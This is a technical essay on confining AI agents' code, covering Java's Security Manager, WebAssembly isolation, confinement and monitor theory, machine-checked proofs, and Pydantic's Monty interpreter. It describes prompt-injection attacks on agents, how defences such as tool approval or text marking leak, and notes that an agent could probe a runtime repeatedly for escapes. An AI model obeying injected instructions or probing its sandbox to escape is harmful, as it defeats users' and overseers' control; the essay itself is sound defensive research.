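Dean and colleagues also anticipated a problem that agents now have. HotJava asked the user to approve each operation outside the current policy, and Dean and colleagues predicted that some users would stop reading the questions and just click "Okay". Claude Code's users seem to have done much the same. The researchers proposed a trusted "Save" window instead. The user would choose a file in the usual way, and that choice would give the applet access to that file alone, without a separate security question.

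### Why Java gave up the Security Manager

The purpose of the Security Manager changed as Java grew. Mullan (2021) explains in *JEP 411*, the proposal to phase it out, that Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, so checking before every dangerous operation was feasible. The rule was simple, since local code could do anything and applets could do very little. Java 1.2 replaced this rule with permissions for every program, including local ones, intended to limit the damage from accidental flaws as well as malicious code.

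Mullan's main reason for abandoning this scheme is that developers hardly used it. Someone who wanted a program to read files from only one directory also had to list every other permission the program needed, because the Security Manager could not restrict just one kind of access. If a library needed a permission, the application that called it usually needed the same one, unless the library's author had taken special care. Many developers found it easier to grant every permission. The checks were slow enough that Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line. Permissions could also combine unexpectedly, so that a series of individually safe operations had an effect that should have required a stronger permission.

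By 2021 the original threat had largely disappeared too, because Java no longer supported applets. Mullan adds that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Mullan and Buckley argue that most current attacks use malicious data rather than malicious code.

The checks took a lot of work to maintain. Mullan and Buckley count more than 1,000 library methods that had to check for permission and more than 1,200 that had to assert their own rights, as the time library did. Developers had to review every change to these methods with the permission scheme in mind. After Java 17 began to warn that the Security Manager would be removed, they saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. Inside Java's *JEP targeted to JDK 24* (2024) records the November 2024 decision to disable it permanently in Java 24. Oracle's *The Security Manager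 Is Permanently Disabled* explains that Java 24 ignores the settings that used to control it.

Mullan and Buckley recommend isolating Java programs from outside, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own restrictions. In the 1990s this would have been too slow for applets. Wallach and colleagues measured a call between two separate processes at 230 microseconds, compared with 0.2 within one process. Java programs crossed between trusted and untrusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time, so hardware protection would have made them seven to nine times slower. The invoice program makes only a few host calls. Even at the 1997 speed of 230 microseconds per call, three of them would add less than a millisecond, so an agent's harness can also put a hardware boundary around the bytecode machine with little delay.

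### A small WebAssembly module

Engineers from Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple designed WebAssembly to run code in browsers safely and quickly. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly*, by Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, presents it as a response to the limits of JavaScript, until then the only language built into the web. Programmers can compile C, C++ and many other languages to WebAssembly.

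A WebAssembly program is a module that declares its memory, its functions and everything it needs from the host. Suppose a module has 65,536 bytes of memory and one import, a host call named `pay` that takes a supplier's number and an amount. Its only function receives an address `i`, stores 144 there, and then pays 144 euros to supplier 7. Before running the module, the runtime validates it by tracking the types on the stack, such as `i32`, a 32-bit whole number.

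| Instruction | What validation establishes | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `local.get i` | the function has a parameter `i` of type `i32` | i32 |
| `i32.const 144` | this adds a constant | i32, i32 |
| `i32.store` | the module has a memory, and an address and a value are on the stack | empty |
| `i32.const 7` | this adds a constant | i32 |
| `i32.const 144` | this adds a constant | i32, i32 |
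| `call pay` | the module declares `pay`, and the stack holds the two numbers it takes | empty |

If the programmer left out the 7, the runtime would reject the whole module because the call would have only one number on the stack. Validation would not catch a swap of 7 and 144, because it checks only that both are 32-bit numbers, not which is the supplier and which is the amount.

The value of `i` isn't known at validation, so the runtime has to enforce the memory limit during execution, a coarse limit that the p-Machine lacked. If `i` is 2000, the store changes four bytes of the guest's memory. If `i` is 70,000, the address lies outside the memory, and the runtime stops the guest with an error before the function reaches `call pay`, so no money moves.

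*Bringing the web up to speed with WebAssembly* (2017), a summary of the paper by Haas and colleagues, explains why the damage stays inside the module. The guest's memory is separate from its code, the execution stack and the runtime's own data, so a faulty or subverted module can at worst corrupt its own memory. This depends on the runtime working correctly. In *on "binary security of webassembly"* (2020), a Firefox engineer whose job was mostly to add features to the browser's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine reports that almost all of the resulting bugs were security bugs.

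WebAssembly also has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary place. Programs use structured blocks and loops, and a branch can only lead to the start of a loop or the end of a block that encloses it. This makes validation much simpler, because the validator can determine what every branch will leave on the stack. Dean and colleagues recall that an early attempt at a secure version of Fortran, described in Anderson's report, failed completely because its designers overlooked the consequences of one kind of jump.

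### Imports and files

The harness has to supply a function for the import `pay`, or the module doesn't start. That function can map supplier 7 to the electricity company, reject every other number and refuse amounts above 200 euros. The module can't open a file or connect to a network, because it imported no function for either.

This reverses a default in Java, where an applet gained access if a library routine's programmer forgot to call the Security Manager. If a harness programmer forgets to supply an import, the guest loses a service. In 1997, Wallach and colleagues built a similar system for Java that hid classes from an applet or replaced them with safer versions before the applet ran. The applet could not get the originals back.

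The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of imports for use outside browsers, treats files as capabilities. Before the guest starts, the host opens the directories it wants to share and gives the guest a numbered handle for each. To open a file, the guest must pass one of these handles and a path inside that directory. No call opens a file by its full path alone. If a harness shares only a directory of this month's invoices, the guest has no way to request the user's photographs.

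A guest can easily guess a handle's number, but the number refers only to an entry in a table that the host keeps for that guest. The table is outside the guest's memory, so the guest cannot forge an entry as a p-Machine program could. WASI's host still has to check paths correctly. Wallach and colleagues sketched a Java object that gave access to one directory in the same way, and they warned in a code comment that it would be safe only if it properly handled `..` ("go up one directory") in a path.

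### Memory errors inside the guest

Suppose a larger version of the invoice module, compiled from C, keeps the ten amounts in `due` at addresses 2000 to 2039 and the supplier's number at 2040. A bug makes the program store 144 in `due[10]`, one element past the end, which overwrites the supplier's number. The runtime allows the store because address 2040 is inside the guest's memory. The program then calls `pay` to send money to supplier 144. Nothing outside the guest has changed, so the boundary has held, but the guest is now requesting the wrong payment, and only the host's list of suppliers can stop it.

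*Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) found that many classic flaws of this kind, which common defences have made unexploitable in native programs, are exploitable again in WebAssembly. It describes the result as a "perhaps surprising lack of binary security". One missing defence is the stack canary, a known value that a compiler places beside important data so that the program can detect an overwrite. *Fuzzm* (Lehmann, Torp and Pradel, 2021) adds that some errors are even easier to exploit than in native code. A related dissertation, *Program analysis of WebAssembly binaries*, also notes that WebAssembly cannot protect parts of memory, such as constants that should never change. These errors matter in practice because about two-thirds of the WebAssembly programs in a 2021 survey came from languages like C and C++.

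WebAssembly 3.0, released in September 2025, lets compilers give a module several separate memories. It also lets the runtime manage typed objects outside those memories, which suits languages such as Java and Kotlin. A stray write to one of these objects can't overwrite part of another. C and C++ programs still normally keep all their data in one plain memory, so the errors that Lehmann and colleagues describe remain possible.

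For an agent, the consequences depend on what else is in the guest. Any code in a module can use all the module's imports and file handles. If one guest handles both the user's bank statements and a stranger's attachment, an error in reading the attachment could expose the statements. A harness can limit this by starting a new guest for each task and giving it only the files and calls the task needs.

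### Which additions lasted

The additions that lasted don't require anyone to write a policy. Java still checks array bounds and prevents programs from forging references, and Mullan counts this memory safety among the platform's main protections. WebAssembly also checks bounds automatically, but for the guest's memory as a whole rather than for each array. Few developers were willing to predict everything a program would do, which Java's fine-grained permissions required.

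Telescript's resource limits disappeared along with the product, so we can learn little about their merit from their history. The idea remains useful, since today's harnesses set similar caps.

Java's history is stronger evidence about the Security Manager's usability than about its security. Developers avoided it, but that doesn't show that a well-written policy would have failed. The case against it also comes from the people who had to maintain it, though other projects, such as the Tomcat web server, dropped their own support for it too. The decline of applets also removed much of the need for it.

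WebAssembly's long use in browsers also does not prove that it can confine an AI agent. It may have escapes that nobody has found, since Java's class loaders still had serious flaws after three years of public attention. Someone attacking a browser usually has to prepare the code in advance, but an agent can write a program, read the error message and try again many times within one task. This lets it explore a runtime in a way that few web pages do.

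WebAssembly's advantage over Java may also shrink. Java's checks were manageable with eight packages but became a burden when more than 1,000 methods needed them. Each service that a harness adds to its imports makes the agent more useful, but it also adds host code that has to check its own arguments.

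## What theory and machine-checked proofs establish

Unlike WebAssembly's years of use in browsers, a proof can rule out every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Theory also shows that a checker that only watches a program run cannot enforce some protections, including secrecy. This limit matters for an agent that reads private mail and then acts on the outside world.

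### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The customer can use wrong output as evidence for a complaint, but will usually see no sign that the service has passed the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A solution has to stop any program from leaking, but it may leave a misbehaving program unable to continue.

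Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

| Kind of channel | Lampson's examples | Lampson's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the owner can read, a message to the owner's program, or the locks that stop one program from writing a file while another reads it | Identify every kind of storage the system maintains and prevent its misuse. For the locks, let the service continue with a copy of the file. |
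| Legitimate | The bill for the service, which the owner has to receive | Let the customer determine the bill from published prices |
| Covert | The service's effect on the speed of the system | Make the service's load follow the customer's specification, for instance by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses |

A service that keeps data between calls can pass that data to its owner when the owner next calls it, so Lampson required a confined program to keep no data between calls. A harness that starts a new guest for each task meets this requirement for the guest but not for the agent, because the model's prompt still contains the earlier results.

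The simplest rule sufficient for confinement would forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but that is impractical. Lampson's alternative lets it call programs that the customer trusts not to leak, and requires every other program it calls to be confined too. For the invoice agent, that means trusting the host's code for `pay` and confining a stranger's `find_payee`.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also thought blocking covert channels might require a lot of resources. A customer who could accept some leakage might instead limit how much information a channel can carry.

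### A ceiling on what an output can carry

Suppose an output can take one of n values. Anyone who sees it learns at most log₂ n bits, because k bits can distinguish only 2ᵏ possibilities. This ceiling holds whatever the guest does, so the host can set it without understanding the guest's code. The count has to include every outcome that an outsider can tell apart, including no payment at all. Four versions of `pay` would have these ceilings:

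| What the host lets the guest choose | Possible outcomes | Ceiling per use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay a fixed amount to one supplier | 2 | 1 bit |
| Any whole number of euros up to 200, to one supplier | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| The same amounts, to any of eight suppliers | 1,601 | 10.6 bits |
| Any amount up to 200 euros in cents, to any of eight suppliers | 160,001 | 17.3 bits |

Lampson similarly estimated that the bill could leak "a few bits or tens of bits" if its form was suitably restricted. The ceilings add up over repeated uses, so ten payments of the second kind could carry up to 77 bits. Adding a free-text payment reference would raise the ceiling far more than adding another supplier.

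The figures leave out the time of each payment, which the host would have to fix or count separately. They also do not measure harm, since a single bit can reveal whether someone has a particular illness.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a checker such as Anderson's reference monitor could enforce. The checker stops a program whose next step would break a rule. It has a record of the run so far, but no information about later steps or about what the program would have done with other inputs. It can therefore enforce a rule only under three conditions. Here p(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable.

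1. The rule judges every run separately. A program with the set of runs S obeys it if p(σ) holds for each σ in S.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If p(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
3. Every violation appears after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, it is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property, meaning roughly that a definite bad thing never happens. Schneider's examples include access control and a rule that forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. The checker for the second rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and stops the program if it tries to send anything in the "file read" state. The equivalent rule for the invoice agent would forbid `pay` after `read_mail`. This is easy to enforce, but it would prevent the agent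 from ever paying an invoice it had read.

A monitor cannot make a program do something useful. In Schneider's example, a shop has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything except deliver the goods, but the shop can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor can block a wrong payment but cannot ensure that the right one goes out on time. It also cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource, because time keeps passing even when the monitor stops the program. It can, however, enforce a limit measured in execution steps.

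Schneider thought a software virtual machine could run a monitor with little overhead, because the loop that executes each instruction can also update the monitor's state. The monitor must still be tamper-proof and always invoked, as Anderson required. A rule about sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

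Schneider's conditions are slightly too broad. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) showed that no real monitor can enforce certain rules that meet them, even if a computer can evaluate p on any finite run.

### Why secrecy involves several runs

Noninterference is a strict definition of secrecy from Goguen and Meseguer (1982). It requires that one group of users' actions have no effect on what another group can observe. Clarkson and Schneider express it in *Hyperproperties* (2009) as a condition on the whole set of a system's runs. For every run t, the set must contain a run t′ that has no secret inputs but the same public events.

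Suppose the secret is the user's private mail and the public event is a payment of 144 euros. Whether the payment reveals anything about the mail depends on what the agent would have paid if the mail had been different, and a monitor watching one run cannot observe that. Noninterference fails Schneider's first condition, so no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that rule.

Removing behaviour can make secrecy worse. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system can output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options leaves only runs that were possible before, but the output now always equals the secret. By contrast, removing runs never breaks a safety property. A monitor cuts runs short, and whether it does so may depend on a secret.

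A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary. For example, forbidding every message after the agent reads a file keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

Another reply is to analyse the program before it runs. A type checker or theorem prover can reason about all of a program's possible runs, which a monitor in Schneider's sense cannot do. But Hamlen and colleagues found that a monitor with access to the program's text could run the same analysis as soon as the program loads. It can also enforce rules that no analysis can decide exactly for every program, such as a rule against writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer. The monitor only has to act when the program attempts the write. An analysis has to finish before the program starts, so for a rule like this it must reject some harmless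 programs to be sure of rejecting all the harmful ones.

Rewriting a program can do more. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a directory containing a file whose existence is secret. An untrusted program may list the directory, but it has to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this rule, because it would have to decide whether the program behaves the same way in two different worlds. A rewriter does not have to decide. It changes each request for a listing so that the answer leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others no longer receive anything to react to. (There are also rules that no rewriter can enforce.)

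The host of a bytecode machine can approve or refuse the guest's calls, and it also chooses what they return, so it can keep a secret from reaching the guest. For example, a `read_mail` call that returns only messages from the electricity company protects the rest of the inbox without any analysis of the guest's code. The host still needs a reliable way to identify those messages.

### Proofs about WebAssembly

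A compiler that translates WebAssembly to machine code and adds a check to each memory access is a kind of rewriter. Schneider warned that rewriting requires trust in the tools that modify the program. Several groups have since used computers to check proofs about WebAssembly and the programs that run it.

*Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt, 2018) translates the language's definition into Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The main theorem is type soundness. If a module passes validation, then at every point it has finished, has stopped with an error, or can take another step, and each step preserves the types. The two numbers that `call pay` needs are therefore always on the stack when it runs. Attempting the proof exposed several errors that readers had missed in the draft specification, even though it had been written with unusual care,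 and the official text was changed to fix them.

The theorem is about the language and does not cover the compilers in browsers. Watt also verified an interpreter and a type checker written in Isabelle. The theorem assumes that host functions return values of the types they declare and leave the machine's state well formed. It does not cover whether `pay` sends the money to the right company.

*Iris-Wasm* (Rao, Georges, Legoupil and colleagues, 2023) came closer to establishing confinement by proving that an unknown, possibly hostile module can affect other modules only through the functions those modules explicitly export. This theorem is also about the formal language, so an error in a real runtime could still break the separation.

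*Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a compiler that translates WebAssembly to x86-64 machine code. A machine-checked proof establishes that the code it produces stays inside its sandbox, whatever module it came from. The proof assumes that the real processor behaves like the formal model used in the proof. It covers isolation but not correct translation, so the compiler could still translate an addition wrongly, and the invoice program could then request the wrong amount without accessing memory outside its sandbox.

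The host's side of the boundary needs its own proof. WaVe, which Johnson and colleagues presented in 2023, is a runtime that provides WASI's file and network services. They used an automatic verifier for Rust to show that these services stay within the guest's memory when handling its requests, and give it access only to permitted files and connections. The proof assumes that the operating system behaves as they described it. It also depends on a separate mechanism to isolate the guest's compiled code, which vWasm's proof addresses. Proofs of this kind do not normally rule out leaks through the processor's timing.

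### The model as an arbitrary source of programs

A proof about an agent has to deal with a model whose behaviour nobody can specify. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming nothing about what the model writes. The developer writes the harness in Haskell, a programming language whose types show what effects a program may have. The harness sends the model a prompt, a list of functions the model may use and the type its answer must have. The model replies with a program. The harness checks the program's type, returns any error to the model for another attempt, and runs the program only if it passes.

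In the simplest example, an online calculator accepts only programs of type `Int`, a whole number. If a visitor asks it to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial, and the model writes a program that does both, the type checker rejects the program because deleting files gives it a type that includes input and output. Haskell has a few functions that hide effects from the type system, but developers can restrict the model to Safe Haskell, a subset that excludes them.

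Types can also express finer rules. The invoice agent's developer could define a type `Payee` that only `find_payee` can create, and a `pay` function that accepts only a `Payee` as its first argument. The model could then sort and compare payees, but it could not turn an account number from an email into a `Payee`. The checker would also catch a call that swaps the supplier and the amount, which WebAssembly's validator misses.

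The theorem covers any property that the language guarantees for all programs of a given type. It establishes that the same property holds when those programs contain calls to a model. The proof treats the model as an oracle, an arbitrary computable function that takes a prompt and returns a program, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces each call to the model with an ordinary Haskell function that consults the oracle, checks the type of the resulting program and runs it if it passes.
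2. A generated program may itself call the model, so each call carries a limit on how deeply such calls can be nested. At depth zero the function returns nothing.
3. If the replacement leaves the observable tool calls unchanged at every depth up to n, it also does so at depth n + 1, because a program generated there can only make calls of depth n or less.
4. The result is an ordinary Haskell program with the same type and the same tool calls as the original. The language already guarantees the property for it.

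The argument holds whether or not the model is competent or honest, and even if someone has injected instructions into its prompt. The property can also concern the whole set of a program's runs, so it can be a secrecy property as well as a safety property. But the proof covers only tool calls with observable effects, leaves out their timing, and assumes that the type system guarantees the property.

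Zhou and colleagues tested an implementation called ELBA on 105 combinations of task and attack, set in a simulated Slack workspace. The models they used resisted every attack even without a policy, which made the test uninformative. So they simulated the worst case by replacing the prompt of any model that read an injected instruction with the attacker's text alone. The policy lowered the agent's privileges to those of the source whenever it read untrusted data. Over seven rounds, each model faced 735 attacks:

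| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The theory predicts the perfect score, so the result mostly shows that the implementation contained no obvious mistake. The benchmark had counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a harmless fixed web address, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found no violation. The drop in the share of tasks the agents completed, from 67% to 76% without the policy to 40% to 48% with it, is more informative. In the ordinary version of the test, agents with the policy still completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks where data came from.

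The loss depends on the rule. In another experiment, the agent compiled bibliographies and could only write entries that came from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with a search tool. The restricted agent also made about a quarter as many calls to the model. It rarely needed to do anything the rule forbade.

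### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

Noninterference is too strict for most useful agents. A payment amount should depend on the invoice in the user's private mail, and an assistant that arranges meetings must reveal when its user is free. A list of exceptions for every task would be long and easy to get wrong. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

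A leak is a pair of runs in which the user's secrets differ and the attacker sends the same messages but observes different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the attacker could also get the reference agent to reveal the difference between those two secrets, possibly by sending different messages. If a meeting assistant sends the calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injected "send your calendar" reveals only what a meeting request would. If the injection also extracts a password reset code, which the plan never sends, the agent is not relatively secure.

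The main theorem concerns a fence, a monitor that withdraws tools. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proves that every plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof allows the model to follow any injected instruction at any moment and include any secret in the call. However, it assumes that each injection consists of a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

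Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents. These are some of the verdicts:

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool after the first untrusted read | Leaks, because an injected call can come before the withdrawal |
| Return withdrawn tools during the same model session | Leaks, because the old email is still in the prompt |
| Allow one message per run | Leaks if an injected call can use up the allowance first. Secure against injected messages if the plan sends its own message before reading untrusted content |
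| Have the user approve a tool | Leaks, because an injected call can use the approval |
| Have the user approve the exact message | Secure if the attacker sees only the messages. Leaks if the attacker also sees when they arrive |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks unless the model respects the marks |
| Allow only listed web addresses | Secure against the two attacks modelled. Others can leak through whether a call succeeds |
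| Label private data and refuse to send it | Secure, but also blocks the honest reply. Leaks if the attacker can read refused requests |
| Label data, but let the plan choose its next step from a labelled answer | Leaks, because the choice itself reveals something |

The result on exact approval is the most useful of these for the invoice agent. A fence would withdraw `pay` as soon as the agent had read the mail, just as the rule in Schneider's example forbids sending after reading. Approving an exact payment keeps the tool available, but it brings back the problem of users who approve everything without reading it, and Dongol's model treats approvals as trusted.

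An agent can also count as relatively secure when an injection makes it send an entire secret. Suppose the reference agent tells the attacker whether one guess at the secret is right. Each run then reveals at most one bit, but for any two possible secrets there is a guess that distinguishes them, so the definition allows the real agent to send the whole secret. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence meets it. Withdrawing a tool can turn a secure agent into an insecure one, because the reference agent loses the tool too and may no longer reveal what the injection reveals.

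Relative security covers only leaks. Dongol excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without revealing anything. An agent that satisfies relative security might still send a payment to a criminal's account, because such a payment can be a hijacking.

### From the proved model to the deployed agent

Dongol's proofs run to about 31,600 lines of Isabelle. Claude Code helped to generate them, and Isabelle checked every one. The origin of the proofs therefore matters little. The harder thing to check is whether the definitions describe a real agent, and no proof assistant can do that. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployed system would have to meet:

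- A trusted interpreter carries out the plan, so the model cannot skip or change its steps.
- The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- Untrusted content enters the prompt only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker cannot observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
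- A new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker cannot write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not one.

A bytecode machine is well suited to the first three. It can run the plan as the guest's program, and the host can put its monitor in front of every call. The other four depend on software outside the machine, such as the mail program that displays the reply or the service that stores the model's memory between sessions.

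The invoice agent fails an even earlier requirement of Dongol's theorems, which is that a plan must exist before the agent reads anything untrusted. It writes the program containing `pay` after it has read the mail. Agents whose model chooses every call have no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Dongol's version of a tool call also returns only whether the monitor allowed it, which leaves out tools that return data, such as `find_payee`. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model that reads a refusal and then decides when to try again, as coding agents routinely do after errors.

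Language-based control covers agents that write new programs as they go, but its guarantee extends to the whole system only if the whole system is written in the typed language. In the Slack experiment, the tools were in Python and ELBA communicated with them from a separate process, so the Python code was part of the trusted computing base. ELBA also does some of its checks in ordinary library code. Its file library, for instance, follows links at run time and rejects any path that leads out of the permitted directory. If that code were wrong, a program could pass the type checker and still read files outside the directory, such as the user's photographs.

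Each proof also applies only to a particular version. Watt's theorem predates the typed objects and multiple memories of WebAssembly 3.0, so it does not cover them. An operator relying on any of these results has to find out which version of the runtime the proof describes and who wrote the host calls added afterwards.

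## Interpreters that run agents' code, their designs and tests

Developers began letting agents write whole programs mainly to save time and money. Several teams have built restricted interpreters to run these programs. Most published tests of them measure speed and task success, and far fewer examine whether a program can escape.

### Why agents write programs

When a model makes one tool call at a time, the harness has to query it again after every result. If the model writes a program instead, a single reply can trigger many calls, because the program can loop, branch and pass one tool's result straight to another. Intermediate results can stay in the program's variables, so the model doesn't have to read them.

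Pydantic, a software company that develops an interpreter called Monty for agents' code, compared ordinary tool calls with having the model write a program. The small test task was to compare the weather in London and Paris using three tools, which returned a city's coordinates, a temperature and a description. With ordinary tool calls, the agent needed four queries to the model and took 12.2 seconds. Having the model write a program reduced this to two queries and 9.1 seconds, but lowered the cost only from 1.9 to 1.7 cents.

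Longer tasks benefit more. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, which describes the company's hosted version of Monty, reports an October 2026 benchmark of 5,276 runs with five applications and eight models. The tools were the same in both conditions. These are the results on long tasks:

| Model | Success, tool calls | Success, programs | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 14% | 58% | −54% |
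| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64% | 94% | −70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 100% | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83% | 100% | −59% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 100% | −41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 92% | −26% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 94% | 97% | −15% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 100% | 100% | −25% |

The models that did worst with ordinary tool calls gained the most. The gains may be smaller elsewhere, since Pydantic sells the hosted service and tested only five applications, but all eight models used fewer tokens.

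Cloudflare, Anthropic, Pydantic and Port of Context have all released systems that run agents' programs, according to AAIF's *How Port of Context eliminated production agent failures*. Anthropic runs the model's Python code in a container. Pydantic wrote a new interpreter with no operating system inside it.

### How Monty runs a program

Monty accepts a subset of Python, the language many models write most readily. It processes a program in four steps:

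1. It parses the text and rejects anything outside the subset. The subset includes functions, loops and some standard modules, but programs cannot install other people's packages.
2. If the developer has turned on type checking, it compares the program with the declared types of the available functions.
3. It compiles the program to its own bytecode.
4. Its virtual machine, written from scratch in the language Rust, runs the bytecode.

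By default, the program has no access to files, the network or the host's environment variables, where many applications keep their passwords. It can reach outside the interpreter only through functions and directories the developer supplies. If the program uses a name it hasn't defined, Monty looks for that name among the supplied functions and raises an error if it isn't there.

According to Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)*, Monty looks for a supplied function only when a name is undefined, so it silently ignores one that has the same name as a Python built-in function. A developer who tried to replace a built-in with a safer version this way would still get the original. The Java system that Wallach and colleagues built could make such replacements.

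### Pausing at a host call

When a program calls a function supplied by the host, Monty pauses and gives the host the function's name and arguments. The host can run the function, return an error, or wait. Monty then continues with whatever the host returned. Monty pauses at every such call, even when one program makes dozens of them.

The host can also save the paused program as a string of bytes and resume it later, even on another computer. Pydantic says such a snapshot takes a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own operating system). This suits actions that need a user's approval. If the invoice program pauses at `pay`, the harness can show the user the exact account and amount, save the program overnight, and resume it after the user agrees. Dongol also favoured approving an exact message over approving a tool.

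Resuming a program can repeat an action. Pydantic warns that if a remote server shuts down while the host is answering a call, the restored program makes the same call again. Repeating a directory lookup is harmless, but repeating `pay` could send the money twice. The host has to recognise the repeat, for instance by giving each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once.

### Limits on time and memory

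The package page for Monty 1.7.0 (Pydantic, 2026) describes limits on execution time and the number of host calls. The interpreter's documentation, Pydantic's *Monty*, also describes a memory limit. If a program tries to build a string of a trillion characters, Monty raises an error before reserving the memory. An endless loop ends when it reaches the time limit. If the interpreter itself stops responding, the host kills it after a further second by default. The hosted service limits each run to 50 milliseconds of processor time and each session to 20 mebibytes of memory.

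These limits don't cover everything an agent can use up. The clock stops while the program waits for the host, so time spent in a slow `find_payee` call doesn't count. The time allowance also resets with each new piece of code, and Pydantic leaves the host to limit the total. A file on a stalled network drive can hold up the program indefinitely, because the host reads the file with no timeout.

### Start-up times and the maturity label

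Early versions of Monty ran inside the application's own process. Pydantic measured the run time of a tiny program at 4.5 microseconds, or 4.8 milliseconds with type checking. Monty now runs in a separate worker process, so a crash kills only the worker, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. The worker also starts with an empty environment, so none of the host's passwords are in its memory.

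The separate process makes Monty slower to start, but it is still fast. Pydantic compares the time to get a new sandbox and then run ten short commands in it:

| System | New sandbox | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, on the same machine | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms |
| WebAssembly (Wasmtime runtime) | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Remote sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
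| Pyodide (Python compiled to WebAssembly) | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The comparison favours Monty in two ways. Its workers were already started and held in a pool, while the other systems started from nothing. The others also kept no session between commands, so they reran all the earlier commands each time and ran 55 in total. A developer could probably narrow the gap by keeping containers ready with an interpreter running in each.

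The difference also matters less for a single task than the table suggests. The weather task took 9.1 seconds with Monty, mostly because of the model, so a 195-millisecond start would have added about 2%. Fast start-up is more useful to a service that runs thousands of short programs, each in a new sandbox.

Pydantic's *monty* page for version 0.0.21 of the core interpreter describes the project as experimental and "not ready for prime time". Version 1.7.0, released on 24 November 2026, is labelled "Production/Stable". Pydantic chose both labels itself. In August it had said that version 1 would bring a stable programming interface and that it would then drop its warnings about early use. The new label indicates that developers can build on Monty, but it doesn't certify Monty's security.

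### The invoice program, call by call

Suppose the model has read the electricity invoice and writes this program:

```python
account = find_payee("City Electric")
pay(account, 144)
```

Monty compiles both lines and starts the first. It pauses at `find_payee` and passes "City Electric" to the host. The developer's function runs in the host application, with that application's network access, and returns an account. Monty stores the account, then pauses at the second line and passes the account and the number 144 to the host. If the host sends the payment, Monty finishes the program.

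Other programs would fare differently. This is how Monty's documented rules would apply to them:

| What the program tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Open one of the user's photographs | Monty reports an error if the host has shared no directory. |
| Start another program on the computer | Monty provides no way to do this. |
| Call `delete_mail` | Monty reports an unknown name, because the host supplied no such function. |
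| Loop forever | Monty stops the program at its time limit. |
| Pay City Electric 20,000 euros | Monty passes the call to the host. The money goes out unless `pay` checks the amount. |
| Pay 144 euros to an account from a stranger's email | Monty passes the call to the host. The money goes out unless `pay` checks the account. |
| Look up a "company" whose name is the text of a private message | Monty passes the call to the host. The text reaches the directory's operator unless `find_payee` checks its input. |

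Monty settles the first four cases without knowing anything about invoices. The last three depend on the developer's own code for `pay` and `find_payee`.

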